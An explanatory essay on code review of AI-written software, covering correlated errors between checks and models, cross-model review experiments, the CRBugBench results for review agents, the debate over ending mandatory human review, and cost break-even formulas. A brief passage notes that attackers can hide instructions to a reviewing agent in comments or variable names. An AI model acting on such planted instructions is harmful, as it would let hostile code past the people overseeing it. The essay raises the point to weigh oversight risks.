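Evidence from real projects on whether code review improves security is mixed. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite work on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, that contradicts the idea that more reviews and reviewers make code safer. Only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws.

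### What reviewers mostly write about

Reviewers usually see code that already works, at least on the inputs its author tried. To find out what reviewers contribute, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft employees review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. People said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about minor logic errors.

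Much of the remaining value of review comes from making code easier to maintain. A reviewer might ask the author to rename a confusing variable, or to use a function the project already has instead of writing another. These edits don't change what the program does, but they make it easier for the next person to change it safely. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some working, model-written changes for similar reasons.

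Review also teaches a second person roughly how the changed part of the program works, which helps when the author is on holiday or leaves the company. Bacchelli and Bird found that teams became more aware of each other's work and sometimes came up with better solutions. One senior developer told them that review makes people less protective of their code.

Reviewers ask many questions because understanding a change is the hardest part of judging it. A question such as "Can this list ever be empty?" may lead the author to a bug that the reviewer only half suspected.

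Counting comments understates how useful review is for finding bugs. One comment that prevents the loss of customers' data is worth more than a hundred about variable names. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so they would have missed cases in which a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. A low share of comments about defects also doesn't mean that reviewers missed most of the defects, because many changes may have had few.

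### Hours, lines and waiting

Careful reading is slow. The table applies Fagan's speeds to 1,000 lines of code, and its figures for a single reader assume that a pull request reviewer reads as closely as an inspector preparing for a meeting.

| Reviewers | Type of code | Lines per hour | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four inspectors | Systems software | 125 alone, then 150 in the meeting | 59 |
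| Four inspectors | Aetna's business program | 709 alone, then 539 in the meeting | 13 |
| One reader | Systems software | 125 | 8 |
| One reader | Aetna's business program | 709 | 1.4 |

Fixing the errors adds about 16 hours per 1,000 lines of systems code. Fagan considered the effort worthwhile because an error can cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project.

A programmer who reviews 1,000 changed lines a week alone would therefore spend between one and a half and eight hours doing so, depending on the code's difficulty. In Braz and Bacchelli's survey, 62% of respondents reviewed code at least several times a week.

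The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment worked at a similar pace to Fagan's systems programmers. They spent an average of 2.75 hours on programs that averaged 227 lines, or roughly 80 lines an hour, with no clear difference in time between reading and testing. Even at that pace, they found only about half of the faults. A reviewer who approves 500 lines after ten minutes has probably checked little beyond the general approach and the style.

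Reviews can also delay changes, even though a pull request needs no meeting. A review that takes 30 minutes of work can delay a change by a day if the reviewer doesn't open it until the next morning, and each round of corrections may add another wait. The author can start something else in the meantime, but then has to remember the details of the first change when the comments arrive.

Large changes take longer to review and are harder to review well. Fagan found that teams became less effective after about two hours, and recommended at most two such sessions a day. At 150 lines an hour, a team could cover 600 lines a day, so a 3,000-line change would take five days of meetings. A lone reviewer has the same limits on attention and no moderator to call a break. The reviewer must also keep more of the program in mind at once when the change is large.

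Authors can help by splitting a large change into parts that each make sense alone, but some errors arise only from how the parts work together. Developers told Braz and Bacchelli that they already find it hard to see how separate pieces of code interact in ways that affect security, and a reviewer who sees one piece at a time is even less likely to notice these interactions.

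## Do different checks miss the same errors?

Every check misses some errors, so people often combine several low-effort ones. If three checks each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of errors get past all three. Critics of this calculation say the misses coincide, because an error that is hard for one check to catch is often hard for the others too. If all three miss the same 20% of errors, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed.

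### Combining two detection rates

Suppose one check has a detection rate of *d*₁ and another has a rate of *d*₂. If their misses are independent, then

combined detection rate = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)

If the misses are correlated, the share of errors that both checks miss changes. Writing *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two miss rates, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give it as

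share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The correlation ρ is 0 when two checks miss errors independently and positive when they tend to miss the same errors. A positive ρ therefore lowers the combined detection rate.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past bugs from open-source projects. The table, calculated from their percentages, shows how the best agent did.

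| | People caught | People missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent caught | 398 | 321 | 719 |
| Agent missed | 102 | 179 | 281 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

People caught 50% of the bugs and the agent caught 71.9%. Together they caught 82.1%, less than the 86% expected if their errors were independent, because the agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The correlation is small, about 0.17, but it raises the number of bugs that both missed from about 141 to 179.

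The researchers built the set from equal numbers of bugs that reviewers caught and bugs discovered later, so the 50% doesn't measure how well people review code. The 64.2% is more useful, since it measures what the agent adds after a human review. Even that may be too high, because the set can't include bugs that nobody ever found.

Using two checks also adds false alarms if a team investigates everything that either one flags. If each check wrongly flags 10% of correct items, independently of the other, together they wrongly flag 19%. Investigating only the items that both flag cuts this to 1%, but two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors would then catch only 64%.

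### Programs that fail together

Engineers had a similar argument in the 1980s about N-version programming. In this method, several programmers separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would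 have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved two or more versions. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer allowed for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification.

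Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally drawn the fairly modest conclusion that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reran the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support that conclusion. The agents wrote 69 versions from the original specification, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Using different programming languages hardly helped. The counts in Shape of Code imply that at least 416 of those 429 inputs made two or more programs fail in each of the three languages.

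Voting was still worthwhile. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

### Errors that language models share

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate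 models, even from different developers.

A model used as a grader overestimates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks the mistakes they share with it as correct. Researchers found this when they used one model's answers to grade the others.

A panel of judges has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth as

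*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. The panel did no better than its best member. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

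Choosing a second model from a different family has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using two kinds of probe to read the models' judgements from their internal states. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

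Adding a more accurate second model can reduce shared misses more than adding one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept about 10% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to about 8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to about 6%.

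### Models reviewing each other's code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same 116 programming-contest problems. After one model wrote a program, the same model or the other one reviewed it and returned a final version. The reviewer could not run the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Faulty programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
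|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own faulty programs, so a model can catch many of its own errors. Claude fixed five more of them, but it was also the better programmer, which may explain the difference. No combination of the two models did better than Claude alone. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's code, it fixed no more programs than Claude did and broke ten more, in one case by replacing a working method for finding a running median with a faulty one.

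The experiment had no condition in which GPT-5.5 retried each problem without seeing its first program, so some of the fixes may have come from making a second attempt rather than from reviewing the first. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting that had stopped the testing software from reading the program.

Yang and colleagues more directly compared repeated reviews by one model with reviews by different models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the bugs on average. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, while combining reviews from three different models raised it to 59.8%. On this test, using different models added nothing beyond the small gain from repeated reviews.

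### Rules that the code does not show

A second reviewer can't help much if neither reviewer knows the rule the code breaks. Zietsman (2026) argues that without a written specification, an AI reviewer checks code against itself rather than against what the user wanted. Zietsman planted one bug in each of 15 short Python functions and had each reviewer read each function five times.

Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake about leap years, in every run. In the next five functions, each bug broke a convention of a particular trade, and Claude's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The bug it always missed was in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points. The function drew a straight line between the rates, but the market convention uses logarithms. In every run, Claude criticized the order of the data instead and judged the function correct.

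For the last five functions, Zietsman used four reviewers. The table shows how many of five runs found each bug.

| Rule broken | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in the gas industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
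| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Adding Gemini to the panel would have exposed the fuel bug, which swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude's output described the swapped times as correct in all five runs. But no combination of these reviewers would have caught the diagnosis bug, which broke the rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis.

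Tests written from the rules caught all 15 bugs. Zietsman acknowledges that this comparison favours the tests, because their author knew where each bug was. Two of the four reviewers also ran on Anthropic models. The experiments had one bug per rule, so they can't show how often such misses happen in real projects, but they show that repeating a review or adding models can't replace missing information.

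In an early run of the second experiment, the functions' descriptions accidentally stated the conventions, so the reviewer could compare the code with those conventions. Zietsman had to remove these statements to test what the model knew by itself. A user can do the opposite and put the relevant rules in the prompt.

### Tests written by the author of the code

If a model wrongly calculates that 20 items at 10 per page need three pages, it will write tests that require three, and the faulty code will pass.

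*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that models' programs passed the models' own tests up to 40% more often than the official tests. The difference shrank to at most 5% when the models chose only the test inputs and correct solutions supplied the expected outputs. Wrong expected outputs therefore seem to cause more of the difference than poorly chosen inputs, so it makes sense to check the expected outputs first when time is short.

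A model's tests miss more errors when it has already seen its faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests generated after faulty code had a detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than for tests generated independently. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) also warns that a separate testing agent can pick up the first agent's misunderstanding by reading its code, explanations or tests.

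Having a different model write the tests may matter less than hiding the code from the model that writes them. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tested models' repairs to code after a software library had changed. Tests written by the same model that wrote the repair let through 16.1% of wrong repairs, while tests written by other models let through 18.7%. The models apparently wrote all these tests without seeing the repairs. A model's skill at writing tests seemed to matter more than whether it had also written the repair.

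Tests can also reject correct code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests from a specification alone. Depending on the model, the tests rejected 13% to 84% of wrong programs but accepted the correct human-written program only 30% to 56% of the time. The range for wrong programs is imprecise because it comes from only 7 to 20 projects per model. Because a failed test may itself be wrong, someone needs to compare it with the original request before changing the code.

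### When one check weakens another

The combination formula assumes that adding a check leaves the others unchanged. But people may put less effort into one check when they expect another to follow, as NASA's developers seemed to do when reading code they could test later.

Suppose a careful reader catches 60% of errors and an automatic check independently catches 30%. Together they should catch 72%. If the reader relaxes and catches only 40%, the two together catch 58%, which is slightly worse than the careful reader alone.

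A second check can also change what people look for. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones. The reviews didn't save time either.

Knight and Leveson report that some engineers argued that running two versions of a program would make it safe to test each one less, and that one proposal suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. If the versions share faults, a team that cuts testing for this reason has less protection than it expects.

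### Measuring what a second model adds

To find out how much a second model adds, researchers would need to measure how many errors it catches that the first model missed. They would also need to compare it with running the first model again, and with using the better model alone, at the same cost. Otherwise, a gain from extra attempts or greater ability could be mistaken for a gain from using different models. They should use errors from real work, and also count the correct answers that the second model spoils.

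*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) calls it "genuinely open" whether mixing models from different developers helps, and notes that repeated answers from one model have beaten mixtures of models on reasoning tests. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were about equally accurate.

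Such a study also needs a large sample. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty programs and GPT-5.5 fixed 21, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 140 faulty programs per reviewer, by a standard calculation.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more models all fail together, so researchers must record that separately. Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have solved those problems. A statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2%.

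Finding shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues can detect some without them. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In the models' written answers, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't detect the rest, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

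## Should people still review code that a model wrote?

AI agents can now write a change to a program, open a pull request and revise the code when somebody objects. Many teams still require a person to read the change before it is merged. Some engineers would let a second agent approve most changes. Others think somebody on the team has to read and understand the code the team runs.

### The case for ending mandatory review

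Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on code review, and useful feedback often takes more than a day to arrive. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that this effort is no longer worthwhile, because agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost.

People review code to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of each other's work. A human reviewer usually sees only the changed lines, whereas an agent can also read the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of each function. The agent can fix a problem and run the tests instead of just leaving a comment. To spread knowledge and keep the team informed, it can explain each change in writing and update the documentation when the change is merged.

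Monperrus also argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines whose errors show up only when somebody runs the tests or traces the data through the program. Checking them properly takes so much effort that reviewers approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. Review also becomes a bottleneck, because agents write more code every year while the number of reviewers stays roughly the same.

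On this view, the value of human review depends on how many defects people catch that agents would have missed. That number shrinks as agents improve, but an hour of a developer's time still costs the same.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. People would also handle changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given, and any change the agents report being unsure about. An agent's approval would be enough for ordinary features, bug fixes, updates and tidying.

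Monperrus answers several objections. One agent might silently approve a bug, so several agents built on different models should have to agree. The writing and reviewing agents might miss the same security flaws, so a specialised security model should also check the code. Design documents and separate meetings can deal with architecture. The answer to prompt injection is weaker. An attacker can hide an instruction to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence.

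This is a position paper with no new data, and some of its evidence doesn't fit the claim. Agents' high scores on SWE-bench show that they can write fixes that pass tests, not that they can find bugs in other code. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of such fixes. Monperrus cites a 2015 paper for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, but that paper was published long before agents wrote code. Requiring several agents to agree helps less if they make the same mistakes, as agents did in the N-version experiment that Monperrus helped run.

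### The case for keeping a human reader

Supporters of human review worry first about accountability. If a change deletes customers' records, somebody has to answer for it, and an agent can't. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." The researchers sampled 3,100 blog posts and forum threads, had a language model label the arguments in them, and built a theory of cause and effect from the labels. The theory describes developers' beliefs well, but it doesn't test whether those beliefs are right.

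Many open-source projects take a similar view of accountability. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and that 74% of those policies required human involvement. But, as with a lawyer's signature, an approval doesn't guarantee that the reviewer read the code carefully.

People may also know requirements that nobody wrote down. If an agent tidies a monthly report by removing an empty column, a reviewer might remember that a customer's software counts columns and will break. Monperrus exempts changes that depend on such knowledge, but this exemption is hard to apply because the agent and the person who assigns reviews may both fail to realise that a change depends on it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked practitioners what makes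 AI-written pull requests harder to approve than human-written ones. Among the 158 who found them harder, 40.5% cited missing project context, the most common reason.

Another 27.2% mentioned needless complexity, duplicated code and other threats to maintainability. Monperrus replies that agents can enforce naming and coding conventions, and that pull requests are the wrong place to judge architecture. That answers only part of the complaint, because reviewers won't learn from an earlier design document that an agent later added a second function for reading dates.

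The last worry is that a team will stop understanding its own program. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers usually fail when they try to change code they don't understand, so writing code forces them to learn. But they can approve an agent's change that has already passed its tests without understanding it. Agarwal and colleagues call this loss of understanding comprehension debt. In their theory, it keeps growing because people who understand less of the program review the next change less well.

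Monperrus answers that agents can explain any change on request, but admits that teams would lose some of the informal conversation through which they pass on unwritten knowledge. Pair programming and mentoring would have to replace that conversation. An explanation also has to be read and learned from to be of any help.

Spinellis's argument for review also gives some reason to doubt it. People tend to overestimate how well they understand things, and AI-written code looks plausible even when it is faulty, so a reviewer may sincerely approve code they have misunderstood. Spinellis advises reviewers to be more vigilant, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that this won't achieve much unless people also change how they review.

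### How many bugs review agents catch

The best evidence on bug-finding comes from CRBugBench, the benchmark Yang and colleagues used for their results on combining people and agents. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company. Each task is a past pull request containing a bug that people later confirmed.

For half of the public tasks, a reviewer had caught the bug before merging. The researchers found these bugs by searching review discussions for comments that reported a bug and led to a fix. For the other half, somebody discovered the bug after merging. To find these, the researchers started from a fix that closed a bug report and looked up which earlier pull request had last touched most of the lines the fix changed. This method can pick out the wrong one, such as a pull request that only reformatted a line, so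 a language model checked whether the earlier change had introduced the bug. The researchers then inspected 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

The agent received the title and description of the request and the repository as it stood at the time, with the later history removed. Nobody told it that there was a bug. It listed its comments in order of severity, and three language models judged by majority vote whether any of the first five described the known bug.

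| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs discovered after merging | Cost per review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 | 5 |

Across both kinds of bug, the best detection rate rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in July. At that pace, agents may already be better at finding bugs than these figures suggest.

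The agents usually opened the right file but often missed the bug in it. They opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in about 8% of their steps. Running code sometimes helped. On one task, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed program on some of them, and showed that it worked for only two of nine livestream pages.

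Agents also relied on what the author had written. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. These authors were honest, which makes deliberate prompt injection more worrying.

Detection was worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and requests that were themselves bug fixes. It was much better when the bug was visible in the changed lines, as 46.1% of bugs were in the public projects but only 22.8% were in the company's code. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the company's code, and the difference in visibility explained only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the public projects' later fixes in training, but they can't have seen the private code.

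The headline scores support removing reviewers, but the company result is stronger evidence against it, because much commercial software resembles those private repositories, with rules and history that outsiders have never seen. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams could merge narrow, low-consequence changes without a person's approval, but that a person should make the final decision on anything consequential.

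### What the benchmark cannot measure

CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and usually at most one described the known bug. The others could be real bugs that nobody recorded, minor suggestions or mistakes. The benchmark also has no set of correct changes, so it can't show how often an agent would block one. A team that wants agents to approve or reject code needs that false alarm rate as much as the detection rate, especially since models in earlier tests rejected many correct functions.

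The benchmark also doesn't settle how people compare with agents. Yang and colleagues report that people did relatively better on maintainability problems, while agents did relatively better on severe bugs and on reliability, meaning whether the program keeps working under stress. Part of this pattern may come from how they collected the bugs. A severe bug that a reviewer misses will probably lead to a bug report and enter the dataset as a human miss, but users may never complain about clumsy code that a reviewer missed, so that miss goes uncounted.

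People probably wrote most of the changes too, since the tasks go back to 2015. Agents may make different mistakes, and people may be better or worse at spotting those.

### What a review agent costs

In automatic code review, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 78% as many bugs as Opus 5 for 21% of the price. Raising Luna's effort setting from low to maximum increased its detection rate from about 36% to 57% but cost 23 times as much. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of problems raised its detection rate by about five percentage points for roughly the same price, but the same request did little for Opus 5.

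Commercial products can cost more. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement from March 2026, says a review costs an average of $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then try to filter out false alarms and rank the rest. After Anthropic adopted the system, the share of its own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system reported findings on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues.

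These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The rise to 54% shows that the product comments more often than people did, but it doesn't measure how many of the comments mattered. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but busy engineers may ignore a wrong comment instead of marking it, so the true share could be much higher. The company leaves the decision to approve changes to a person.

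Somebody also has to deal with the comments. If each one takes five minutes, six comments from Opus 5 would take half an hour of a developer's time, which costs far more than $2.97. A second agent could handle them instead, but it would also have to decide which ones are wrong.

### What reviewers do with agents' pull requests

If reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code, project records should show some sign of it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Agents alone had reviewed another 22.7%, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing only 15.9%.

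In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones, with unreviewed requests included in the totals. Whether people take part therefore seems to depend more on the project than on the author. Their comments did differ, however. About 26% of their comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written requests.

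Records of review comments can't show how carefully anybody read the code. They count a maintainer who types "looks good" after ten seconds as a human reviewer, but miss one who studies a change for an hour and approves it without commenting.

Human review of agent-written code also seems to be becoming more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. For 40.1% of agent-written requests, only the developer who had asked the agent for the code reviewed it. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

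Reviewers report being stricter with agents. The two papers by Rahman and colleagues, both from October 2026, use the same survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, so they aren't independent evidence. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would most often approve after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
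| Would most often approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block a change if one part remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause a review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written requests less. These answers suggest that reviewers don't approve such requests automatically, but people's accounts of their own reviewing are unreliable, as the earlier survey of security in code review showed.

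The survey supports Monperrus more clearly on workload. Rahman and colleagues report in the second paper that 77.8% of respondents had seen an increase in review requests since AI-written ones became common. People who want to reason through every critical case will struggle if the queue keeps growing.

### Reading after an agent has commented

Many teams compromise by having an agent comment first and a person decide. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 experienced developers, who reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch, some from comments by GPT-4, and some from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

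| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's comments | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete list | 100% | 57 minutes |

The differences in time could be due to chance. GPT-4 had found 42% of the problems on average, and developers who saw its comments added few of their own and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Across all the reviews, developers who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started with GPT-4's comments.

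GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current agent would probably give reviewers a better list. Reviewers might then keep nearly everything on it, as they did with the complete list. But if people mostly accept the agent's list and add little, their approval hardly protects against what the agent missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic comments only after the person has finished reviewing. That takes more of the reviewer's time but preserves an independent reading.

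### Judging code by its author

Reviewers may also treat the same code differently depending on who they think wrote it, which researchers call provenance bias. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw pairs of AI-written fixes for real security flaws and chose one from each pair. After each choice, the researchers attributed one fix to a human and the other to AI, and let the participant switch.

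Participants switched away from their chosen fix in 17.2% of cases when the researchers labelled it as AI-written, and in 6.5% when they labelled it as human-written. The difference came from the students. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, but that is too few cases to show whether professionals are free of the bias. The statistical test also treated each person's four choices as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

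In another experiment, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes that the researchers had labelled as human or AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Asking agents for smaller and simpler changes may therefore improve review more than hiding or showing the agents' names.

### Where the two sides part

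The two sides agree on more than the title of Monperrus's paper suggests. Monperrus would still have people review risky changes, and Yang and colleagues would let agents merge trivial ones. They disagree about the many changes in between, such as an ordinary new feature in a company's billing system.

The answer depends partly on whether human reviewers would catch enough serious bugs that the agents missed. CRBugBench results can't settle this, because the benchmark doesn't measure how well people review code, and its reviewers weren't facing a queue of agents' changes. The answer also depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which changes rely on unwritten requirements. If nobody can, the exceptions Monperrus allows will miss some of the changes they are meant to cover. The sides also disagree about whether a team needs to understand its code when an agent is always available to explain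 it.

A fair trial would use ordinary changes written by agents, excluding those that both sides agree a person should review. It would randomly assign whole teams to one of two procedures for a year. In one group, agents would review and approve the changes. In the other, a person would read each change before seeing the agents' comments, then decide whether to approve it. The trial would assign teams rather than single changes because a developer who reads half of the changes may still understand most of the program.

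The researchers would count working hours, delays, serious faults that reached users, and correct changes that reviewers blocked. Outside experts, unaware of which procedure was used, would check a random sample of merged changes for unnoticed faults. At the end, each team would repair a planted fault in its own program, once with an agent and once without. If teams without human review did as well as the others with an agent but much worse without one, the decision to keep human review would depend on how often a team expects to work without an agent.

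A trial of whether human review reduces serious faults would have to be large. If 2% of agent-approved changes caused a serious fault and human review cut that to 1.5%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 10,800 changes in each group, and more if faults cluster within teams. The trial still wouldn't show who should be responsible for a fault. A company could make a manager responsible for code that nobody read, but the manager would have to agree.

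## When each check is worth its cost

A check is worth running if the losses it prevents are, on average, larger than the cost of running it and following up on what it flags. For example, even if a trial showed how many serious faults human review prevents, a team would still have to decide whether preventing them is worth the reviewers' time.

### The break-even rule

As before, let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The rule also uses three amounts of money: the cost *c* of running the check on one item, the cost *r* of following up one flag, and the loss *L* avoided by catching one error. *L* is the damage the error would have done minus the cost of fixing it now.

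The chance that an item is wrong and the check catches it is *bd*, so the check prevents an average loss of *bdL* per item. It raises a flag with probability *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*, because it flags some correct items too. The check therefore pays when

*bdL* > *c* + *r*[*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Dividing by *bd* gives the smallest loss at which the check is worthwhile:

*L* > *c*/(*bd*) + *r*/precision

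The second term is the effort spent on false alarms. At 25% precision, someone has to follow up on four flags, on average, to find one real error.

Suppose one program change in five contains a bug. The best review agent on CRBugBench caught 72% of the bugs for about $3 per review. If a developer whose time costs $100 an hour spends ten minutes reading the agent's comments, that adds $17. The developer reads every comment, right or wrong, so the $17 belongs in *c* and there is no separate follow-up cost. The review costs $20 in total and is worth doing if a bug costs more than 20 / (0.2 × 0.72), or about $140.

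That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the developer needs half an hour for the comments, it rises to about $370. If only one change in 20 contains a bug, it rises to about $560.

### Pricing a second check by what it adds

Now assume that a human review takes half an hour and costs $50. On CRBugBench, people caught 50% of the bugs, and people and the agent together caught 82%.

| Review | Cost | Bugs caught | Pays if a bug costs more than |
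|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $20 | 72% | $140 |
| Person alone | $50 | 50% | $500 |
| Agent, added after a person | $20 | 32 points more | $310 |
| Person, added after the agent | $50 | 10 points more | $2,450 |

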